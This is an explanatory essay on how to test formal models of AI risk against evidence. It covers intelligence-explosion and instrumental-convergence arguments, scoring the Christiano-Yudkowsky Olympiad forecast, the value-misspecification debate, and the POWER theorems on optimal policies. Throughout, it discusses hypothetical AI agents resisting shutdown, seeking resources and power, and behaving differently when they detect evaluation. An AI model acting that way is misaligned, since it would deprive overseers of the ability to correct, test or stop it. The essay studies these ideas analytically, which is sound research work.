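# Testing formal models of AI risk against the evidence

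## What formal models of AI risk claim and what it means to test them

A formal model of AI risk is a set of explicit assumptions about advanced AI from which its author derives a conclusion by proof, equation or simulation. Some models concern behaviour, such as whether a system with an arbitrary goal would resist being switched off. Others concern how fast the technology would develop and when it would reach particular milestones. Researchers wrote many of these models before anything like the systems they describe existed, and people still rely on them in arguments about AI policy.

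Suppose someone published a model ten or fifteen years ago and concluded that advanced AI would do a certain thing. Laboratories have since built capable systems, and researchers have observed how those systems behave. Should a reader now trust the model more, trust it less, or regard it as untested? The answer depends on details that are easy to overlook: the exact wording of the claim, its conditions, what the author already knew, and how much a reader must assume to apply a result about an idealised agent to a piece of software.

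### The two oldest arguments

The idea of an intelligence explosion came first. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, traces Good's mechanism to a 1959 text and quotes Alan Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon outstrip human powers.

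Instrumental convergence is the claim that some intermediate goals, such as surviving or acquiring resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies present "unless explicitly counteracted". His conference talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if it is switched off, so that outcome scores very low by its own measure of success, and it acts to prevent it. For similar reasons, it tries to acquire resources and protect its goal from change. Omohundro supported this argument with a theorem from economics that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function (a numerical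 ranking of outcomes). For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. He expected self-improving systems to remove such flaws unless the drawbacks of doing so were too great.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its name and a more careful wording. He argued that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He tied the reason to survive to goals that extend some way into the future, and noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. He was more cautious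 than Omohundro about rationality, since an agent that expects nobody to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. He also denied that convergence makes behaviour easy to foresee, because one can predict that an agent will pursue resources without being able to predict how.

### What could count against a model

Both arguments began as prose, and later researchers turned parts of them into mathematics. For example, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) proves results about an agent that always takes the best strategy open to it. It concludes that Omohundro and Bostrom were right "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". A correctly proved theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, so no observation of an AI system can refute it. Observations can only test whether the theorem applies to real systems.

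Applying a theorem about an idealised agent to a trained system takes bridging assumptions, the extra premises that connect the two. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) complained that most earlier writing on the subject used abstract concepts from classical AI without grounding them in modern machine learning. Their own premises were that developers train one large neural network on a great deal of data, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, using rewards learned from human feedback, and stop training it once it is in use. They also hypothesised that such a network would learn to plan towards goals, in the sense that it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour leads to some favoured set of outcomes. They called it an open question how far existing networks did this. A reader may doubt any of these premises,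 but researchers can check them, whereas they cannot check whether a system is "sufficiently advanced".

A parametric model has numbers in it and an equation that joins them, and either can be wrong. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, reported a dispute that shows both possibilities. At a workshop in 1992 the participants discussed how far computers fell short of the raw processing power of the brain. If the shortfall is a factor G and computing power doubles every d years, parity arrives after

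d × log₂ G years.

A minority of researchers thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power. Another minority conjectured that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be as much as ten orders of magnitude. With an illustrative doubling time of eighteen months, closing the smaller gap would take about 15 years and the larger about 50. Better neuroscience could show that an estimate of the gap, G, was wrong. A lasting slowdown in chip-making would be a more serious problem, because the doubling time, d, would no longer be constant and the equation would have the wrong form. The growth equations for self-accelerating AI research can be wrong in both ways.

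A dated forecast can turn out to be wrong, as Good's did when the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet come.

Much published work mixes theorem, parameters and dates, or at least argument and date, and an assessor has to evaluate them separately. Good's missed date doesn't weaken his argument about machines designing machines, because that argument contains no date. Good also believed that the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks prescient now that neural networks dominate the field. But this success doesn't support his argument either, because the argument makes no use of neural circuitry.

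### Predictive validity with a single history

An assessor wants to know a model's predictive validity. The term comes from psychological testing, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the standard procedure for establishing it. An investigator gives people a test, later obtains an independent measure of what she wants to predict, and computes the correlation between the two. If the correlation is high, the test has predictive validity. For example, an employer who doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks may still use a block test because the scores predict something he does care about. For a model of AI risk, predictive validity is how well the model's advance implications agree with later observations.

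The borrowing is loose, because an employer can test hundreds of applicants and calculate a correlation, whereas AI has only one history, which nobody can rerun. The observations in that history are not independent, since a few companies build the leading systems with broadly similar methods. Ten systems that all accept shutdown may therefore provide much less evidence than ten independent observations. A single miss is also weak evidence against a probabilistic forecast. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 60 percent, a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still be wrong on four in ten such forecasts.

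One remedy is to look for intermediate consequences, so that there is more to check than the final event. Vinge, for example, expected automation to replace higher- and higher-level jobs on the road to superhuman intelligence. He also described what we might see if he was wrong. If the brain were far more powerful than most people supposed, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvement. People who propose such models seldom say which observations would count against them, though doing so makes the models much easier to assess.

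A rival model also helps, because an observation supports one model over another only where their predictions differ. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discussed a critic of Omohundro, Mark Waser, who held that cooperation and trade are convergent goals and that intelligent systems must therefore become ethical. But the agent in their model also trades and cooperates, as long as that yields more than taking resources by force. Watching an AI system cooperate with people who could easily switch it off therefore does little to decide between the two views. A case where force would yield more would be informative, but nobody would want to set that up with a powerful system outside a simulation.

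Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that the outcome measure used to check a test is sometimes no more valid than the test itself. In their example, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as "rigid", partly because the patient leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. A researcher who labels an AI system's behaviour "power-seeking" makes a similar judgement, so someone has to check the label before counting the behaviour as evidence for instrumental convergence.

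### Predictions, fitted facts and conditions

Philosophers of science distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit a fact already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether prediction deserves more credit from the nineteenth century onward. William Whewell thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result correctly by chance. John Stuart Mill found it strange that scientists would give such coincidences much weight. John Maynard Keynes argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some independent ground for it, and that this ground, rather than the timing, makes the hypothesis stronger.

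A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher supports giving more credit to a hypothesis that predicted the data than to one fitted to it afterwards. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the sequence and adds a guess about the hundredth. Another predicts all hundred flips beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same hypothesis about the hundred flips, yet most people would trust the second person's final prediction much more, because 99 successes are strong evidence of a reliable method. Colin Howson gives a counterexample in which someone draws many tickets from an urn, with replacement, and estimates the share of black ones from the draws. The estimate is fitted entirely to the data but is still well supported, because there is good independent reason to believe the model of the drawing.

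For models of AI, this suggests that a growth curve fitted to past data gains little support from matching those data, unless there are independent reasons to expect a curve of that shape. Whether the author used the data to build the model matters more than whether the data predate it. The same applies to theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares said openly that their model was not meant to surprise anyone and that they wanted it to capture Omohundro's intuitions, so its agreement with those intuitions is not new evidence for them. The proof is useful because it shows which assumptions lead to the conclusion.

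Many of the claims are also conditional, with the form "if A, then B". Until A holds, the absence of B is not evidence for or against them. In Good's claim, A requires a machine that far surpasses people at everything intellectual, including machine design. Omohundro's requires a "sufficiently powerful" system and Bostrom's requires a sufficient level of intelligence, but neither specifies a threshold.

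Chess programs now beat every human player, but none of them resists being switched off as Omohundro's robot would. This probably doesn't refute him, because he was describing systems that act in the world and have at least some ability to model the future effects of what they do. An ordinary chess engine can only choose moves on a board, and none of those moves can stop someone from unplugging it. But if chess engines don't count for this reason, "sufficiently powerful" can't mean "very good at the task". It has to mean something like "able to foresee what happens to its goal if someone switches it off". Once an assessor has fixed that wording, a system that meets it and still accepts shutdown is evidence against the claim. A defender who raises the threshold after every such case makes the prediction impossible to test.

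The phrase "unless explicitly counteracted" also needs careful reading. Developers train today's AI assistants to comply with users and operators, so a compliant assistant may fall under this exception rather than be a counterexample. Comparing it with a similar system that lacks that training would be a better test.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Even when the antecedent holds and the prediction fails, logic does not identify the culprit. Write M for the model, B for the bridging assumptions, C for the claims about how the test works, and O for the expected observation. The prediction has the form

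(M and B and C) implies O.

If O does not occur, at least one of M, B and C is false, but the result alone does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Cronbach and Meehl described a version of it in psychology. They wrote that if two tests that supposedly measure the same trait fail to correlate, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in one test, the other, or the idea of the trait.

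If researchers tell an AI agent that they are about to shut it down, and it does nothing despite having a way to stop them, there are several possible explanations. Instrumental convergence may be wrong. Training may have produced a system that does not plan towards goals, or one whose goals end with the current task, in which case Bostrom's argument never applied to it. The agent may also have failed to notice that it could prevent the shutdown, or recognised the situation as a test. Ngo and colleagues cite an old experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. The opposite result is just as ambiguous, because an agent that blocks its shutdown might be acting out a story from its training data rather than reasoning instrumentally.

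Researchers can still test a formal model by varying the assumptions behind the test one at a time. They can make the way out more obvious, give the agent a longer-lasting goal, or disguise the test. But a defender of the model may blame whichever assumption is most convenient and stop there. Karl Popper called such a repair ad hoc if nobody can test it independently, and Imre Lakatos later developed a theory of which repairs count as progress. "The agent knew it was a test" is a respectable defence only if its proponent says how one could find out.

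An assessment that takes all this into account proceeds in the following order:

1. Record: find what the author published, when, and which facts were already known.
2. Statement: write the claim out exactly, with its antecedent, exceptions and any date or probability.
3. Derivation: add the bridging assumptions and work out what one should observe, and what a rival model implies instead.
4. Test: check that the antecedent holds, then compare the expectation with what happened.
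5. Diagnosis: if they disagree, vary the assumptions to find the one that failed.
6. Remaining use: decide what the model is still good for.
7. Revision: change the faulty part, and derive something new that could show the change to be wrong.

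## Establishing what was predicted and scoring the result

An assessor should establish what a model predicted before looking at what happened, because people who know an outcome tend to read it into old texts, even texts they wrote themselves. The assessor should record both the prediction and what people with rival views expected at the time.

### A forecast and its terms

In November 2021 two AI researchers, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argued about whether an AI would soon win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly competition for school students. Christiano set out the terms a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). The question was whether an AI built before the competition would win gold under contest time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put his own probability below 8 percent and Yudkowsky's above 16 percent.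 Shortening this to 8 percent against 16 percent would leave out the conditions and the fact that both figures are bounds.

Yudkowsky put the probability at 16 percent or more, and said he would have to look into the matter before saying how much higher he would go. He also noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, the public contest they were using as a definition, required developers to open-source the AI before the first day of the competition. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and his forecast covered only whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. A company that won gold with a secret system would therefore have met the terms of his forecast, though not those of the original challenge.

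"By the end of 2025" and "before the 2025 IMO" also differ by about five months. Christiano discussed the difference in a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he would have said 10 percent if developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December, and far more if they could attempt any past Olympiad at any time. His first estimate was much lower, based on a snap judgement that 2025 was out of reach. Within a week, he looked at old problems and medal cutoffs and raised it. An assessor could therefore quote several numbers from him, but has to use the one he settled on for the event being scored.

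Authors also amend their wording. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities) to kill everyone before anyone commercialised self-driving cars. He later called this "incautiously put" and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if" or "would very tentatively guess that". The assessor should keep every version with its date, because "expect" suggests a probability above one half, whereas "would not be surprised" is compatible with almost any probability. The assessor should also define "commercialised", since running a paid taxi service in one city is much easier than putting self-driving cars on general sale.

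### Crediting a vague statement

Later in the same discussion, Ngo asked for rough guesses about the most impressive technology that companies would sell before AGI killed everyone. Yudkowsky offered a "scifi scenario" of online anime companions carrying on impressively humanlike conversations. He said this would not surprise him, because people could release one without a regulator's approval or a major corporation's support. Companion apps of roughly this kind now exist, and an admirer could easily list the remark as a successful prediction.

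Yudkowsky's remark deserves very little credit, because he attached no date or probability to it and would not have been wrong if the companions had never appeared. Ngo replied that he had expected something more advanced, so the remark doesn't seem to separate their views either. One way to check a supposed hit is to ask what would have counted as a miss. Yudkowsky's reason is easier to test this way than his example, because it implies that AI products that need no approval should spread sooner than those that do, which could turn out to be false.

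### Charging a model with a prediction it never made

The opposite error is to hold authors responsible for a prediction they didn't make. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, people noticed that it usually grasped what they meant and gave sensible answers to moral questions. Some took this to refute older arguments from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They thought MIRI had said AI would not understand human values.

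Matthew Barnett made a subtler charge in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), and he opened by asking readers not to confuse it with the cruder one. His argument relies on keeping three things apart:

- Understanding: the system has an accurate model of what people value somewhere inside it.
- Specification: people have a function they can query, which tells them how good an outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Barnett calls the task of obtaining one the value identification problem.
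- Motivation: the system acts to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

A system could understand human values and still be useless for specification, because it might lie or stay silent when asked about them. Barnett agreed that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle. He claimed that MIRI expected both specification and motivation to be hard, and that GPT-4 is evidence that specification is easier than MIRI had suggested.

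The older texts give him a good deal of support. In a parable by Yudkowsky, a person wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building, and the genie grants the wish by throwing her out of it. "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," Yudkowsky comments, and he stresses how many separate things people value. Soares wrote in 2016 that "safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". He also said that the critical work was to design a process that learns the right objective and to correctly connect the system's choice of actions to that objective.

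MIRI's defenders can also quote its past writing. Its 2017 technical agenda warned that it would not be enough to build systems "smart enough to figure out the intended goals", because developers must also get them to pursue those goals. It compared such a system to people, who know what evolution "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway. As Soares recalled the older view, an AI could of course learn about human values by reading and watching people, but "the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky similarly replied to Barnett that the complexity of wishes mattered because developers would have to get something complicated into the system's preferences, and getting it into the system's predictions does not achieve that.

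The agenda describes a system that understands its makers' intentions and disregards them. Showing that a system understands human values therefore can't refute the agenda, so the crude charge against it fails.

Barnett can claim that MIRI's researchers presented specification as a serious difficulty in its own right. The two passages from Soares count against the defence that they only ever worried about motivation. Barnett can also point out that GPT-4 generally carried out people's intentions as well as describing them. However, he can't infer from this that a much more capable system would care about human values, and he says that he doesn't. GPT-4's answers about ordinary cases also don't test edge instantiation, another difficulty that MIRI discussed, in which the outcome that scores highest on a slightly wrong objective may be a bizarre extreme. A function can rate everyday outcomes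 about as well as a person does and still go badly wrong when a powerful optimiser searches for the outcome it rates highest.

MIRI's researchers can claim that nobody has yet tested their argument about motivation in a superintelligent system. But that is only part of their original argument, which was also about timing. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger argued that programmers have to write an AI's first objective before it is clever enough to tell them what to write, and that their mistakes persist after it becomes clever enough. Barnett suggests that MIRI thought specification was hard partly because it expected machines to understand language only just before AGI, too late to help. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did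 not predict GPT-4's level of language ability so early, and that this changes some of their models of AI.

The clearest failed prediction in the dispute seems to be about the order in which abilities arrive. Useful language understanding came well before superintelligence, so developers can use it while they are still deciding what to train a system to do. It is still unclear how much this helps with shaping a system's motivation. Nobody can score the prediction numerically, because the older texts contain no probabilities and no threshold for what would have counted as easy.

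The dispute also shows why an assessor should work from texts rather than memory. A year later, Barnett stood by the content of his post but admitted that careless wording had made the misreading predictable. A reviewer of the post observed that someone who read Yudkowsky's essays in 2024 probably has a more accurate idea of their contents than someone who read them in 2008, and suggested that this applies to Yudkowsky himself. According to another reviewer, Yudkowsky later added a disclaimer to the parable denying that it is about AI, so anyone who checks the essay now should separate the original text from the disclaimer.

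### Scoring with numbers

When two forecasters give probabilities for the same event, an assessor can calculate how far the outcome favours one over the other. The Bayes factor is the probability one of them gave to what happened, divided by the probability the other gave to it. Multiplying it by the odds one held beforehand gives the odds one should hold afterwards:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor.

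In the Olympiad forecast, Yudkowsky gave an AI gold a 16 percent chance and Christiano gave it 8 percent, so a gold favours Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16 / 0.08 = 2. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be the better forecaster would then favour Yudkowsky 2 to 1, a move from 50 percent to about 67 percent. Someone who had favoured Christiano 4 to 1 would then favour him only 2 to 1.

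Christiano had given a 92 percent probability to no AI winning gold, and Yudkowsky had given it 84 percent, so that outcome would have favoured Christiano by a factor of about 1.1. Because both men had said that gold was unlikely, people would have learned little from its absence about which of them to trust. Christiano measured the possible gains in bits, the base-2 logarithm of the factor. Yudkowsky stood to gain one bit if an AI won gold, and Christiano about an eighth of a bit if none did.

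The Brier score measures one forecaster without a rival. If p is the stated probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)².

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The score for several forecasts is the average of their individual scores. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

| Outcome | Christiano (8%) | Yudkowsky (16%) | Bayes factor |
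|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 0.846 | 0.706 | 2 in favour of Yudkowsky |
| No AI wins gold | 0.006 | 0.026 | 1.1 in favour of Christiano |

The score gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe, without exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes the chance is b but states p, her expected score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(p − b), so her expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals b.

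The two measures can give quite different impressions of the same result. The outcome was a gold, according to a comment under Christiano's post, which reports that the Manifold market resolved to yes and that he confirmed it. The Bayes factor favours Yudkowsky, while the Brier scores show that both men did worse than someone who had said 50 percent. One commenter had publicly said 30 percent in 2022, which gives a Brier score of 0.49. The Bayes factor would also have been 2 if the forecasts had been 2 percent and 1 percent, but the Brier scores would then have been almost identical, at 0.960 and 0.980. The Bayes factor is better for comparing two models, and the Brier score is better for judging whether a forecaster's probabilities deserve trust over many questions.

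A forecast stated as a bound is hard to score because the forecaster can choose the exact number after the result is known. If Yudkowsky had said after the event that "at least 16 percent" meant 40 percent, he could have claimed a factor of 5 in his favour. But a forecast of 40 percent would also have counted more against him if the event had not happened, favouring Christiano by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 1.1. Christiano therefore asked him to state any higher number in advance, and after writing to him treated the forecast as exactly 16 percent.

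### From a medal to a theory of takeoff

The two men were interested in the Olympiad because of a larger disagreement about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. The factor of 2 cannot be applied directly to their theories of takeoff, because it compares their guesses about a mathematics competition. Comparing the theories would require the probability of an AI gold if takeoff will be fast and the probability if it will be slow, and neither can be derived from the theories without further assumptions. If these were, say, 12 percent and 10 percent respectively, the factor would be 1.2, and even odds on a fast takeoff would rise only to 55 percent.

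Christiano gave several reasons to expect a small difference. He said the forecast mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Machine theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, so the result could provide little evidence about extrapolating trends. His expectation of continuous progress applied to crowded fields with heavy investment, and theorem proving had attracted little investment. He and Yudkowsky were even optimistic about similar methods. When a commenter objected that a twofold update was far too strong and proposed a factor of 1.05, Christiano largely agreed that a factor of 2 was unreasonable to recommend to observers.

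Even so, he wrote in the same post that a gold might move him from 30 to 50 percent on a "hard" takeoff, a Bayes factor of about 2.3. He reasoned that a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors set the pace more than the smooth scaling of machine learning does. A gold that came from steadily scaling up general-purpose models would support that reasoning much less, so the size of the update ought to depend on how the winning system worked. He also said he might go from 25 to 40 percent on transformative AI by 2040. This second update is about when powerful AI will arrive, and an early arrival is compatible with a gradual takeoff.

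### Selection and judges

The Olympiad question was also not chosen at random from the two men's disagreements. Christiano noted that Yudkowsky had picked the claim of Christiano's that Yudkowsky most disagreed with, which makes an error by Christiano more likely than on a typical question. Yudkowsky had first named other things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, which bears much more directly on takeoff. Christiano was willing to bet on that but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could collect before the world was about to end. They settled on the Olympiad question because they could resolve it, although it was much less informative.

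People also remember predictions selectively. Suppose a writer makes forty predictions over a career and gives each a 10 percent chance. If the probabilities are right, about four will come true, and admirers who quote only those four will make the writer look prophetic. Critics can likewise make a forecaster who gave forty predictions a 90 percent chance look unreliable by quoting only the four that failed. Only the full list shows that both forecasters were well calibrated. If nobody kept a full list, an assessor should say so and give the remembered hits little weight.

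A longer list of questions helps only if they are reasonably independent. Christiano wished for a larger portfolio of bets, and ten independent results with a factor of 2 each would multiply to 1,024. But suppose the ten questions concern ten benchmarks and all depend on whether one training method works. Once the method has worked, both sides would expect the remaining benchmarks to be beaten, and the combined factor might be little more than 2. Multiplying the factors is valid only if, under each model, learning one result would not change what to expect from the next. The same problem affects the grading of AI 2027, a scenario that contains many forecasts about the same few years.

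The person who declares the result may have a stake in it. The Manifold market resolved to yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, so the two parties were judging their own forecasts. Christiano reduced the scope for disputes by publishing detailed rules before the 2025 competition. He allowed no partial credit and required the system to finish each day's problems in 4.5 hours. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. However, he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, even though companies also have a stake in their results. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* also named a third person to decide if the bettors disagreed.

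### The demand for advance predictions

All of this assumes that someone made a prediction. In their 2021 discussion, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about expected utility theory, which seemed to have produced few predictions. The theory, which Omohundro had also used, treats an agent as weighing outcomes by their value and probability. Yudkowsky relied on it in arguing that powerful AI would pursue goals dangerously well. Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with it. He said that if the theory was as deep as Yudkowsky thought, it should have led to surprising discoveries in places where we can check. Probability theory had done so, for example through the central limit theorem.

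Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions are so basic that people already knew them. It implies that people want some things more than others, find some events likelier than others, and combine the two when they act. He compared this to evolutionary psychology's prediction that people will enjoy sex. That prediction is also familiar, but he argued that it is still evidence for evolutionary psychology, because without evolution there would be no reason to expect organisms to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills. He said he would love to have detailed advance predictions, but implied that this was too much to hope for. Because there are only two major examples of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and human beings, he thought people should reason about them as well as they could and hold their conclusions less firmly than a law of physics.

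Ngo replied that people have often overestimated how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know. Predicting results in advance is science's main protection against this error, and Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned by the lack of such predictions.

The Bayes factor compares how probable a fact is under a theory and under a rival theory. It doesn't depend on when the fact became known, so Yudkowsky is right that a fact can support a theory even if everyone knew it beforehand. People's ordinary wants and choices count against a theory on which nobody has preferences, but Ngo didn't hold that theory. He doubted that this abstraction would describe advanced AI well enough to support Yudkowsky's conclusions, and on his view people would still want some things more than others. The evidence Yudkowsky offered therefore does little to settle their disagreement.

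He did make one testable prediction. He said that if developers train a large neural network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to assign weights to outcomes and to possible futures, and roughly multiply them to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. To test this, someone would have to specify how many novel problems are enough and how to detect the weights.

An unstated assumption can keep a theory from being properly tested, as an earlier exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo shows. Yudkowsky had long argued that an AI able to improve itself would become vastly more capable. He conceded that he had missed how far AI could advance through more computing power without improving itself, but maintained that his argument was still correct about self-improving AI and that other things had happened first. Ngo objected that anyone who uses such an argument to forecast the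 future also assumes that nothing else will make it much less relevant, and that this assumption had been false. Yudkowsky agreed that people should state such assumptions, and an assessor should record them as part of the prediction.

Yudkowsky also complained that critics ask for advance predictions selectively. Ngo had recommended an essay on takeoff speeds, and Yudkowsky said much of it explains why its theories should not have to fit even the known history of human evolution. The complaint is fair, and the remedy is to ask every rival for advance predictions too. Yudkowsky did so in another session with Ngo, when they discussed GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model. He counted GPT-3 as some evidence for the outlook of Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, because Amodei seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo then asked what Yudkowsky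 himself had predicted between 2008 and 2015.

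## What the theorems on instrumental convergence prove

Bostrom argued that certain instrumental values help with "a wide range of final goals". Testing that claim requires definitions of a goal, a range of goals and what it means for an action to help. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) provides such definitions and proves theorems from them. The paper also warns that its results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

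### Decisions in a small world

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard description of a decision problem in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). Such a process has a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in) and a finite set of actions. For each state and action, a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached its present state, and the agent can see everything about that state. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the state is the screen and the actions are the player's moves.

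A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent collects that number at each step it spends there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. It is optimal for a given reward function and discount rate if no other policy earns more discounted reward.

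Suppose an agent starts with two possible actions. One shuts it down, leaving it permanently in a state called Off. The other takes it into a room, from which it moves to one of three states, A, B or C, and stays there for good. The agent is so patient that only its final state matters (γ = 1). The reward for Off can be high or low, just like the rewards for A, B and C, so the mathematics doesn't assume that being off is bad.

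The example is in effect a small decision tree. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies instrumental convergence in decision trees, for agents whose goals depend only on the final outcome.

### Power as average attainable reward

A policy's visit distribution has one entry for each state, which counts the agent's visits to that state and discounts later visits. At γ = 0.5, an agent that starts in Off has an entry of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 for Off and 0 for everything else. An agent that starts in the room and goes to A has an entry of 1 for the room and 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 for A. The policy's value is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The visit distributions available from a state therefore represent the agent's options there, with one for Off and three for the room.

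Turner and colleagues follow a philosophical tradition that treats power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In their model, a goal is a reward function, and the agent's ability to achieve it is the highest value that any policy can reach. Averaging that value over many reward functions gives a first measure of power, which they correct in two ways. They subtract the reward of the state the agent already occupies, because it has no control over that. They also rescale the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is

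POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*(s, γ) is the highest value attainable from state s, R(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions under consideration.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If Off has reward r, an agent there collects r / (1 − γ) in total. Subtracting r and rescaling leaves r, which averages 0.5. For the room, subtracting its own reward and rescaling leaves the highest of the three rewards at A, B and C. The chance that all three are below x is x³, so the highest averages the integral of 1 − x³ from 0 to 1, which is 0.75. The room therefore has more POWER than Off.

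An action is power-seeking, in this technical sense, if it leads on average to states with more POWER than some alternative action. Entering the room is power-seeking compared with shutting down. The agent gains only a choice of three places to end up. In everyday speech, power often means power over other people, but there is nobody else in this example.

POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions one averages over. If an observer is certain that Off has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, then Off has a POWER of 1 and the room has a POWER of 0. A general result therefore cannot rely on one convenient distribution.

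### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues avoid this by taking any reward function and considering every permutation of its values among the states. They call an action optimal for "most" reward functions if, whatever the original values were, at least as many permutations strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative. They apply the same definition to probability distributions over reward functions, so the theorems also cover an observer who is unsure of the agent's goal.

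In the example, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states. Shutdown is the better choice only when Off gets the 4, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to assign the rest. In the other 18, the highest reward is in the room. The starting point and the entrance to the room also have rewards, so the full set of permutations is larger, but those two rewards don't affect the choice and the proportion stays the same.

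The proof works by swapping rewards. One of the 6 assignments that favour shutdown gives 4 to Off, 1 to A, 2 to B and 3 to C. If we swap the rewards of Off and A, A has the highest reward, so the agent should enter the room. This swap turns every assignment that favours shutdown into one that favours the room, and it never turns two different assignments into the same one, so at least as many assignments favour the room. Swapping Off with B, or Off with C, produces 6 more each time, which is why the total is 18.

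The 2021 theorems guarantee only that the room is the better choice in at least as many permutations as the alternative. The figure of three quarters comes from counting the cases in this example, not from the theorems. If the room led to n end states and all the rewards were different, it would be the better choice in n / (n + 1) of the permutations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a quantitative version and extends the argument to agents that do not choose optimally.

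The room has a POWER of 0.75 and is the better choice in 75 percent of permutations, but these are different quantities that happen to be equal when rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If rewards were uniform between 0.9 and 1, Off would have a POWER of 0.95 and the room 0.975. The room would still be the better choice in 75 percent of permutations, but the agent would lose very little by shutting down. Counting permutations shows how many goals an action is better for, but not how much better it is.

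### The two main results and their conditions

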